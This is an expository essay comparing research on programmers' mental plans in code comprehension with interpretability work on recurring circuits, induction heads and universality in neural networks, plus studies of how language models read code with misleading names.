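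They explained the difference between languages by role-expressiveness, meaning how easily a reader can tell what each part of a program is for. The reader has to pick out a group of statements, work out its role in the program (such as setting a starting value), and connect that role with the problem. Pascal's many distinctive keywords help with the first step. In BASIC, similar-looking statements can do several different jobs, so a reader gets fewer clues.

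An earlier experiment by Gilmore and Green, from 1984, also suggests that the form of a language affects what people remember. They wrote programs about a gang's getaway in two kinds of notation. One listed actions in order, and the other listed rules linking conditions to actions. People generally did better on questions about sequence with the first kind and on questions about conditions with the second. The effect was weak when people could look at the program but clearer when they answered from memory. So they had not simply translated every program into the same mental form, as Shneiderman and Mayer's model implies they would. The differences Pennington found between COBOL and Fortran programmers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

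Language also affects the order in which people write a program. Davies describes a study in which Green and colleagues found that BASIC programmers wrote almost straight down the page, while Pascal programmers often went back to insert lines. Prolog programmers fell in between. Inserting a line in BASIC could mean renumbering others, which would discourage anyone from starting with a key line and building outward, as Rist describes. Yet the finished Pascal and BASIC programs had very similar structures. A language can therefore make a plan harder to build that way without changing which plan the programmer ends up with.

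### Engineers and computer scientists

The BASIC programmers in the 1988 experiment were engineering students and the Pascal programmers studied computer science, so the Pascal group had probably learned more about designing programs. Davies tested whether this difference in training, rather than the difference in language, could explain the result.

The first experiment compared two groups of 36 students, all with at least 18 months' experience of BASIC. One group studied computer science and had taken a two-term course in program design. The other studied finance, accountancy or engineering and had not taken the course. The course taught students to break a problem into parts by function, but it did not teach programming plans or have students turn their designs into code.

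Each student looked for two bugs in each BASIC program and then tried to correct them. Some students saw programs with coloured plans, some with indentation and some with neither. The two groups of students, only one of which had design training, did about equally well overall, with success rates of 56% and 54%. But the students with design training did better with coloured plans and were better at dealing with plan bugs. They were worse at other kinds of bug, so their training seemed to change what they noticed without making them better debuggers.

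This shows that some BASIC programmers can benefit from cues to plans. It does not isolate the effect of the design course, because the computer science students may also have differed from the others in many other ways. The BASIC in the experiment had a `REPEAT` loop much like Pascal's, which may have made the plans easier to see than in older versions of BASIC.

In Davies's second experiment, two groups of 24 students studied a 30-line BASIC program for two minutes, then had five minutes to type what they remembered. Half of each group saw an unplan-like version with the same starting values as Beta. The students repeated the test five months later, after both groups had taken the same BASIC course and one had also taken the design course.

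The design course seemed to affect recall. At first, the effect of the program's version on recall did not differ significantly between the groups, but after the course, the group with design training remembered significantly more of the critical lines in the plan-like version. However, the two groups did equally well on a debugging test at the end of the BASIC course.

This is better evidence than the first experiment, although the design course was optional and may have attracted students who were already more interested in how programs are organised. The reported degrees of freedom are also puzzling. They should reflect the number of people in this kind of analysis, but they fit a study with far fewer than 48 participants. The direction of the result is therefore easier to trust than its exact strength.

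Davies argued that using plans can't define expertise, because people who were equally good at debugging used them to different extents. Researchers had often used plans both to explain expertise and to measure it, which hid the possibility that equally skilled programmers might differ in this way. The objection is fair, but debugging short programs is only one part of programming. If design training made students better at writing large programs or changing other people's code, neither experiment would have detected it.

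Other evidence supports the idea that plans can cross languages. Besides dividing programs into sections, the programmers in Robertson and Yu's 1987 study sorted the programs into groups that "work the same way". The nine programs in each language ranged in subject from computer mail to bank machines, but the researchers had built them from only three general plans. The Fortran programmers' groupings closely matched these plans, and so did the Pascal programmers', except that a program for running a psychology experiment ended up nearer to a different group. Programmers in both languages also gave very similar labels to matching sections.

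Most of the Fortran programmers were engineering students and most of the Pascal programmers studied computer science, so the two groups agreed despite differences in training as well as language. But the plans were much larger than a counter or a running total. One plan was to read some lists, compare them and print what they had in common, and these steps follow each other on the page. People might recognise such a sequence in any language and still differ in how they deal with interleaved plans. Robertson and Yu's study also came out a year before Gilmore and Green's, so it wasn't designed to answer their objection.

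Some plans may be general because people know them before they learn to program. Anyone who can calculate an average knows that it needs a sum and a count. Robertson and Yu cite Bonar and Soloway's observation that novices also bring everyday knowledge of how to make choices and repeat steps. On this view, beginners lack a way to express those ideas in code. Davies suggests that design training might help them connect the ideas to code, and that a role-expressive language might make the connection easier to see. The goal of a plan could then be general even if recognising its parts depends on language and training.

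### Having plans and using them

In Davies's ranking experiment, experts and intermediates both had plans, but the experts stood out for their speed and their use of conventions. Davies compares this with Kay and Black's research on learning to use a text editor. Beginners first rely on what the commands mean in ordinary English. They then group commands with similar functions, such as INSERT and PUT, which both add text. Later they group commands that they use together to reach a goal, such as PICK and PUT for moving text. In the last stage, they combine these plans into larger ones and learn rules for choosing between them. The programming experiment fits this account if intermediates have formed plans but have not yet fully learned when to use each one.

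Davies and the Yale researchers disagree less on this point than it may seem. Soloway and Ehrlich had always described expertise as including rules of discourse as well as plans, and Soloway distinguished programmers' knowledge from their strategies for using it. Davies's results count more strongly against the view that knowing many plans is enough for expertise. They also show that the Yale theory explained little about how someone progresses from learning a first plan to using plans skilfully.

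Davies proposed that experts keep reorganising plans after learning them, so that the most important part comes to mind first. For a running total, that might be the line that adds each item. Rist's key line, which a beginner has to discover, would then be the part an expert retrieves first, before filling in the starting value and the loop.

Experts may not need to keep the rest of the plan in mind while they do this. Rist noticed that students who finished one part of a program often reread their code to work out what remained. Earlier results had led Davies (1992) to consider whether skilled programmers rely less on memory than novices do, rather than more. The working-memory experiments in Davies's thesis suggest that learning to use the code on the screen is part of expertise. For example, a programmer can write the key line of a running total, look back at it, and then add the line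 that starts the total at zero.

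## Recurring circuits in trained neural networks

People learn programming plans through practice, and a teacher can name a plan and write it out. Trained neural networks also contain useful structures, but nobody wrote them, so researchers have to find them before they can name them.

An artificial neural network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs on a large set of examples.

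Early work described circuits in image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a feature as a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge, and a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. It described a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. A curve-detecting neuron receives input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve. At each point on the curve, a short segment in the matching orientation raises the neuron's activation, and one in the opposite orientation lowers it. Olah and colleagues checked this explanation by setting the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

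Research has since moved mostly to language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most are transformers, whose main components are attention heads and MLP blocks. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. It divides its "attention" among the earlier tokens, and those with larger shares have more influence on what it copies. An MLP block is a group of neurons that processes the information at each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, a shared store from which later components take their inputs. A circuit in a language model is usually a small set of heads and blocks, with the connections between them, that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task.

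### How researchers find a circuit

Given the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model scores "Mary" higher than "John". To find the components responsible, researchers often use activation patching, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes as three runs of the model.

In the clean run, the researchers record every activation as the model processes the sentence. In the corrupted run, the model processes a sentence that calls for a different answer. For example, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. In the patched run, the researchers use the original sentence again but replace one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the score for "Mary" drops, that component carried information the answer depended on.

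Researchers can also do the reverse, putting a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether it restores the right answer. Ablation is a simpler test that replaces a component's activation with zero or an average value.

Even a fairly small model can have 80,000 connections between its components, so programs now do much of the searching for circuits. One of them, ACDC, tries removing each connection and leaves it out if the output barely changes. Faster methods estimate the effect of every connection at once but are somewhat less accurate.

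The last step is to check that the circuit can produce the behaviour on its own. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this by sending corrupted activations through every connection outside the circuit. They looked only at circuits with up to 5% of the model's connections, and searched for the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

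In 2022, Wang and colleagues published the best-known circuit for the John and Mary task, which they found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The circuit works by elimination. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, inhibition heads then steer attention away from "John", and mover heads copy the remaining name.

### An induction head, step by step

An even simpler circuit continues a sequence that has appeared before. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two attention heads in different layers do this.

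| Step | What happens | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it | The position of "sat" now holds the information "comes after *cat*" |
| 2 | A head in a later layer, the induction head, matches the current token against this information | At the second "cat", most of its attention goes to "sat" |
| 3 | The induction head copies the token it attends to | The score for "sat" rises |

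If the model then produces "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, and so on through the sentence. The rule is that after A B … A, the next token is probably B. This works for any A and B, so the circuit doesn't just store common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice, so that knowledge of English doesn't help. A head counts as an induction head if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score.

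Induction heads form suddenly. In the models Olsson and colleagues trained, they appeared after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name was repeated, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

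Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning or merely appear at the same time. Models with only one layer never formed induction heads, since the circuit needs one head to act after another, and their in-context learning stayed poor. When a small design change let a single head use information about the preceding token directly, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small models made only of attention heads, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

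That is strong evidence for small models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the largest models, and they acknowledged another explanation, that the models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time.

### One pattern in several places

A circuit motif is an abstract pattern that appears in several circuits, even ones that deal with different things. Olah and colleagues describe one, which they call "unioning over cases", in the part of InceptionV1 that recognises dogs. Over several layers, the network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to a head facing either way. In principle, a network could use this motif for any object that comes in distinct versions.

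Another motif appears in the curve detectors, which have nearly the same pattern of weights for each orientation, rotated to match the curve. A third motif, superposition, makes networks harder to read because a single neuron can have more than one meaning. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads this information over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves neurons and causes little confusion because cars and dogs seldom appear together.

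Olah and colleagues noticed these motifs by studying individual circuits. Milo and colleagues introduced a more systematic method in 2002, which biologists have used to study gene regulation. The method counts every small pattern of connections in a network, then compares the counts with those from randomly rewired versions of the same network. A pattern that is much more common in the real network may be one of its building blocks.

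The method also works on attribution graphs, which show how a language model's features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. One analysis covered 99 of these graphs, for prompts ranging from arithmetic to creative writing. The random graphs used for comparison kept each feature's number of incoming and outgoing connections, and every connection still ran from an earlier layer to a later one. Feedforward loops, in which A influences C both directly and through B, were more common in all 99 graphs than in their random versions, by about 26 standard deviations on average.

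That regularity is striking, but random rewiring is a weak baseline because it connects unrelated features. In a real graph, features that concern the same words probably connect in clusters, and clusters contain many such loops. The same wiring can also have different effects. On a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, some loops strengthened the answer "Austin". In another loop, the direct connection partly suppressed a more general feature for naming a capital.

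### The same components in several tasks

A network can also reuse the same components or pattern of activity for more than one task. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each moment, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* summarises the result as a network sharing dynamical motifs both between tasks and between the stages of a task. A dynamical motif is a pattern in how the network's activity changes over time, so it can recur without being a fixed piece of wiring.

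Two tasks in the same work show why sharing would be useful. In both, the network receives an angle, which then disappears. After a delay, it must respond with that angle in one task and with the opposite direction in the other. Both tasks require storing the angle, so the network could store it the same way for both. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* describes a standard set of 15 tasks on which networks develop shared motifs. Researchers look for these motifs by finding fixed points, which are states where the activity stays constant as long as the input does.

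The best-known evidence of reuse in language models comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They compared the John and Mary task with questions about coloured objects, using a medium-sized version of GPT-2. In a typical question, the model is given a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to name the colour of the pencil. The two tasks share little vocabulary, but both require the model to pick one item from a list and copy it.

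Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of attention heads for each task. Together the two circuits contained 32 heads.

| Heads | Number |
|---|---|
| In both circuits | 25 |
| Only in the names circuit (three inhibition heads and one that lowers the repeated name's score) | 4 |
| Only in the colours circuit (heads that gather information from the question) | 3 |

The shared heads make up 78% of the total. In both tasks, mostly the same heads detect the repeated word and copy the answer. But the circuit excludes the wrong name on the names task and uses the question to point to the right object on the colours task.

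The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active on this task too, but spread their signal over all the colours. When they adjusted four heads to suppress only the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This adjustment supplied part of the answer, so the gain in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. The response of the later heads matters more. They responded as expected from the names circuit, which suggests that the heads form a unit the model can use with different inputs.

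Li and Subramani (2026) questioned what this kind of overlap means in a later, larger study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They extracted circuits from five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic, the names task and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the greatest estimated influence. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of the examples. They then repeated the analysis with single neurons from the MLP blocks instead of whole components.

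| Measure | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

When circuits are made of whole components, a model uses much the same circuit for every example of a task. But ablating a different task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, so the circuit reveals little about how the model performs that task. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their tasks, but they share few neurons from one example to the next. A second method of finding circuits gave the same contrast, as did a preliminary test on one model with features instead of neurons.

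Li and Subramani suggest that some of the shared components do work that almost any task requires. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks. One of the three shared attention heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. Addition was a partial exception to the overall pattern. Ablating only the components in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on other tasks.

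Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse couldn't tell whether two tasks share a method or merely need the same general-purpose parts. This is a good objection to relying on the 78% figure alone, but a weaker one to the rest of Merullo and colleagues' evidence. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, not the MLP blocks that account for most of Li and Subramani's overlap. They also traced what the heads did, and they point out that another known circuit, for choosing a year later than a given one, shares almost nothing with the names circuit.

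A test that confirms reuse may not show which stage of the computation two tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that some heads are reused between a task written in symbols and one written in ordinary language. Both tasks require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or might only help produce the answer.

### Similar circuits in separately trained networks

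Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and the same training examples can end up with different weights. According to the universality hypothesis, they still learn similar features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2020 after finding curve detectors in four image networks of different designs, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They suggested that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features and use it on each new network.

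Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested the hypothesis in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), using small networks whose calculations they could work out in full. The networks learned to combine members of a mathematical group, a set of operations such as the rotations of a clock hand or the rearrangements of five objects.

Clock arithmetic shows the method that Chughtai and colleagues found. Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. A network can represent 9 and 5 as rotations, combine the two rotations, and see which number matches the result. On a clock with *n* hours, its score for a candidate answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* has the form

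2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*),

where *k* is the number of times the hand goes round as the numbers run from 0 to *n*. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, but *k* can take several values. Here are the scores for 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock with two of them.

| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.73 | −1.73 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.73 | 1.73 | 0.00 |

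Either value of *k* gives the right answer, and using both makes that answer stand out more. For other groups, different kinds of matrix replace the rotations.

Chughtai and colleagues report that the networks consistently learned this general method. But networks with different designs or random starting points differed in which versions they used (the values of *k*, in the clock example), how many they used and the order in which they learned them. The researchers took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they learn the same circuits. Someone who had studied a single network would know the family of possible circuits but not which of those circuits another network had learned.

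The answer also depends on what has to match. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out that two networks can give the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information or contain individual components that do the same job. They applied the last and strictest of these standards, looking for matching neurons in five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activation correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens, then subtracted the correlation they would expect if individual neurons had no special significance.

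Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model, about 1.3%, passed their threshold. The share was about 4% in a smaller version of GPT-2 and about 1% in a model from another family. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to set this threshold. The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. For example, one became active when the previous token contained a comma, and another when the text was about medicine. A low share of matching neurons doesn't rule out matching features, because a network can spread one feature over many neurons, as InceptionV1 does with cars.

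*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training in five models. They appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at later stages. Ablating them made the models' predictions significantly worse, so they are not just a side effect of training.

A circuit can stay recognisable even when its components change. Tigges and colleagues followed the names circuit and several others through training on 300 billion tokens, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one small model, a head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads did the copying, so the model could still do the task. The overall method remained stable in every model that learned it, although the smallest of these models, unlike the larger ones, did not use the heads that detect duplicate names.

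All of these models belonged to the Pythia family and had the same training data and a similar design, which may explain much of the agreement. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* compares how models from several families decide which of two numbers is larger. These models had between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters, more than most of those in the earlier studies. Alibaba's Qwen models had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads provided the crucial information. In other families, this information appeared in earlier layers and was spread over many components. Even on this simple task, models that perform equally well can work in different ways.

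### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits are harder to compare when a network has more than one for the same task. Suppose a network contains two components, A and B, and either can produce the right output alone. A circuit that includes either one will work. Ablating only A changes nothing because B is still there, so a researcher might conclude that A has no role. Large language models contain backup components of this kind, and some become more active when another component fails.

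According to Makou and colleagues, a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and checked every possible circuit. The study found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour without error, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that fitted the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also reports that networks with wider hidden layers (those between input and output) have significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with having a single circuit.

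Makou and colleagues found the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their task resembled the test for induction heads. The model received five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and had to produce the target. They used common words in some versions and rarer words in others. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each of five mixtures of words in each of five models.

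In the largest model, two circuits typically shared less than 40% of the connections that appeared in either. But circuits for the same mixture of words overlapped only one to three percentage points more than circuits for different mixtures, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences between the circuits mattered. They added the connections found only in one mixture's circuit to a core that all the circuits shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other mixtures was 81% to 97% of the gain on the mixture the connections came from. Very few of these connections reappeared when the researchers repeated the extraction. In the four larger models, the connections common to most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The induction heads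 and the heads that feed them belonged almost entirely to the shared core.

The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits from common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the circuits' size, because those from rarer words were larger and included most of the connections in the others. They also built a task with two rules that used different components, and their tests detected the difference. The 75 circuits are therefore unlikely to have performed similarly just because the tests couldn't detect differences, although the study didn't look for differences between features inside a component.

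The method used to extract a circuit can affect which components it contains more than the task does. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same task in the same model, the circuits shared only 23% of their combined components on average. Circuits for two different tasks found by one of those methods shared 56%. A researcher who compares only lists of components could therefore mistake a difference between methods for a difference between mechanisms, or mistake overlap produced by one method for a recurring circuit. Testing each circuit on the other's inputs, as Makou and colleagues did, is a better way to find out whether two circuits do the same thing.

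## Whether circuit motifs do the work of programming plans

A circuit that recurs in several places in a network somewhat resembles a programming plan, since both are small arrangements of parts that do a recognisable job. The circuit might play the same role in the network that a plan plays in an expert's understanding of code. Or it might play that role only for the people who study the network, if they can recognise it as one unit instead of tracing its connections one by one. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, an accountant may read a familiar group of spreadsheet formulas as a single chunk, even though the spreadsheet itself has no schemas.

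### An induction head as a plan

The induction head is a good test case because researchers understand it better than most circuits. The comparison below is an inference from the definition of a plan and the circuit's mechanism, not an experimental result.

| Mark of a plan | Counter plan | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Slots | Any variable can hold the count | Any tokens can be A and B |
| Stable function | Counts the items | Raises the score of the token that followed A before |
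| Combination with others | Can share a loop with a running total | Uses the output of an earlier head, and works alongside other heads |
| Activation by partial evidence | `clients = 0` suggests a later update | A second A suggests B |
| Failure in unusual cases | Readers expect a count to start at 0 when it has to start at −1 | "Mrs" suggests "Dursley" when the next word is "Potter" |

The induction head does fairly well on this list, but it would favour the wrong token in the orders program. Suppose a language model has written the first four lines and the beginning of line 5, `clients =`. A `0` has followed every earlier `=`, so an induction head would raise the score for `0`. Writing `0` there would reset the count on every pass through the loop. A reader who knows the counter plan expects `clients + 1`, although nothing like it has appeared in the program yet.

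An induction head can fill its slots only from the preceding text, while a schema can also supply what the text leaves out. A plan also ties its steps to a purpose such as counting, whereas the induction circuit is not specific to any purpose and continues a surname and a row of zeros in the same way. Language models can write correct counters, so other components must supply the information that a count goes up.

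Li and Subramani consider a more favourable view of general-purpose components, in which training may lead models to develop reusable operations that support many kinds of behaviour and could help them deal with new material. The overlap between circuits for different tasks would then be useful to the model, even if it is a nuisance to researchers. But a component that almost every task needs is more like the plus sign in a programming language than a plan for computing an average.

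### Traces of plans in models that read code

Models that read code are a more promising place to look for something like a counter plan. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) searched these models for variable roles, a classification of how variables behave that Sajaniemi originally based on textbook programs. In the orders program, `total` is a "gatherer" because it combines the orders one by one. A variable that kept the largest order so far would be a "most-wanted holder". Vasson and colleagues connect these roles with programming plans, although a role describes only one variable and a plan can have several parts.

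They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. Across five models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, a probe scored a variable with a particular role higher than one without it about 91% of the time. Replacing the variable's name with a neutral one lowered this figure by less than two percentage points, so the probes were not relying only on the name. However, other names and comments stayed in place and may have helped.

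The researchers also tested programs edited so that the variable no longer had its role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version 81% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% for a classifier that used only the characters in the code. In yes-or-no classification, the probes still assigned the old role to the variable in about 70% of the edited programs. They therefore detected more than the surface of the code, but often not enough to tell whether the variable behaved as the role requires.

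A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. Vasson and colleagues tested whether models use role information by strengthening role-related features while three models wrote programs. In one example, chosen as an illustration, strengthening the feature for a most-wanted holder turned a function that always returned 0 into a working search. But the change often introduced the role and broke the program. Changing the features was not clearly better than changing activations at random at introducing or removing a role while leaving the program able to pass its tests.

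These results about features suggest that the models represent something about what a variable does. They don't identify circuit components that connect a count's starting value with its update, as a counter plan would.

### Misleading names and unusual structure

The Yale experiments detected plans indirectly, by giving experts programs that broke conventions and seeing what the experts got wrong. Several studies have now tested language models in much the same way.

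Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed the variables and functions in programs without changing what the programs did. In one test, they gave a program misleading names from a different program, and the models had to choose between a correct description of the program and a description of the other one.

| Model | Original names | Neutral names, such as `var0` | Misleading names |
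|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For three of the models, neutral names made almost no difference, but misleading names greatly reduced accuracy. Similarly, experienced programmers coped with nonsense names in Teasley's experiment, but false clues can mislead them. The false clue was especially tempting in the models' test because the borrowed names matched the wrong description. In another test, the models had to say what type of data a variable held, which they could determine from the surrounding code. Misleading names did not significantly reduce accuracy there compared with the original names. Names seem to matter most when a question concerns purpose, which is harder to infer from a few nearby lines.

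The models in that study date from 2024, and newer ones differ widely. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested whether models could predict the output of short Python programs, then gave the variables common but irrelevant names or changed the programs' structure, for example by swapping one kind of loop for another or adding code with no effect.

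| Model | Original programs | Renamed variables | Changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | about 76% | about 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |

GPT-5.2's drop may not reflect the same difficulty that experts had with unplan-like programs, although the two look similar. When Spiess and colleagues changed only the programs' inputs, which breaks no convention, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by almost as much, from 99.1% to 79.6%. The model may have had trouble with any departure from the original test, which is well known and public.

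Newer models can still rely too much on names. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on programs that researchers had altered in several ways, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 improved most when the researchers kept the original variable names. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code, so a person reading the reconstruction would see the same misleading names.

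A small study suggests that language models can be better at describing a program than at tracing it. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested patterns in C++ that often confuse people. One is a number with a leading zero, such as 013, which C++ treats as octal (base 8), so it means 11. GPT-5.3 correctly predicted the output of all five test programs when they used ordinary numbers, but only two of the five when they used octal ones. The models explained programs correctly almost every time, and their accuracy fell only to 90% with the octal numbers.

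Pennington's professionals showed roughly the opposite pattern, making more errors about what a program was for than about the order of its steps. The results can't be compared directly because her participants answered from memory, while the models had the code available. But a model might explain a familiar kind of program by recognising it, without working through its steps. Van de Wetering and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that models train on large amounts of code that comes with explanations.

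### Why similar mistakes need not have the same cause

People and models can find the same programs hard for different reasons. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave seven fairly small models 20 short programs from an earlier experiment with 50 computer science students. The task was to predict each program's output. The table shows how often the students and the two most accurate models answered correctly.

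| Group or model | Original names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 34% | 26% |
| Intermediates | 45% | 38% |
| Most experienced students | 40% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 52% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 34% |

The four models trained to reason step by step tended to fail on the same programs as the students, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation, but it got no more than 6% of the answers right in any version of the programs. A model's pattern of errors can therefore resemble people's even when the model can barely do the task. Some programs have more steps to follow than others, which could make them harder for both people and models, whatever method they use.

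The most experienced students did better when the names were misleading, but none of the models did. Le and colleagues think these students relied more on the code's structure than on its names. The improvement may be partly due to chance, because the same students did worse than the intermediates on the original programs. It also differs from the Yale result, where experience made readers more vulnerable to a false clue. The Yale readers filled in a missing line, which they could guess from habit, whereas predicting an output requires following the values.

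Measurements of brain activity raise a similar problem. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, compared recordings from 24 people with a model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds each token. In confusing fragments of code, higher perplexity correlated with a stronger confusion-related brain response (0.47). The correlation was close to zero (0.05) in clear versions of the same code.

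This is useful for finding code that people may misread, but we can learn little about plans from it. Unusual code is rare in both a programmer's experience and a model's training data, so it should surprise the programmer and the model should assign it a low probability. Even a table of how often one symbol follows another would give rare sequences a low probability, though it has no goals or slots.

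Looking inside the model would be a stronger test. Researchers could apply activation patching to the two averaging programs from the Yale experiment, in which the count has to start at 0 in one and at −1 in the other, to find which components change the starting value the model predicts. If the same small set of components had this effect for counters with other names and in other languages, it could reasonably be called the network's counter plan. That wouldn't show that human memory works the same way.

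### Reading a network like a compiled program

People might use circuits as chunks, whatever the network does with them. Researchers already compare their work to reading an unusually difficult kind of program. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) likens a network's weights to a compiled program, which is code translated from a form people can read into instructions for a machine. The researcher Neel Nanda begins with the same analogy in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

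In Olah's version, the activations correspond to the program's memory. People who study compiled programs seldom have variable names, and they have to work out which parts of memory form a variable and what each variable means. Researchers likewise have to divide a network's activations into features and interpret each one. Until they do, a weight is like the statement `y = x + 5` to a reader who doesn't know what `x` and `y` stand for.

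Olah argues that finding meaningful features matters more than dividing the network into modules. A program written as one enormous function is hard to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into coherent variables would be much harder. If that is right, knowing a motif's wiring is of limited use without being able to interpret the features it connects.

Known patterns could still save researchers time. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda's notes on a conversation with someone who analyses compiled software, proposes training a small model to show one kind of behaviour, studying how it works, and then looking for the same patterns in a large network. Nanda describes a match as non-rigorous evidence, so it would serve much like a beacon in code.

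### What electronics technicians remember

People can learn to chunk diagrams of connected parts. In *Chunking in Recall of Symbolic Drawings*, Egan and Schwartz (1979) adapted the chess experiments to drawings of electronic circuits. They first had a skilled technician reconstruct drawings from memory, and the technician recalled the symbols in groups that matched the circuits' functional units.

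In a second experiment, skilled technicians remembered more than novices after a brief look at a drawing, but not when the symbols were placed at random. In a third, the chunks grew larger with more study time. Further analysis suggested that the grouping did not simply reflect which symbols were close together on the page. Egan and Schwartz also thought technicians might identify the type of the whole circuit, such as a power supply, and use it to work out which parts to look for in memory, which is closer to using a schema than to remembering a picture.

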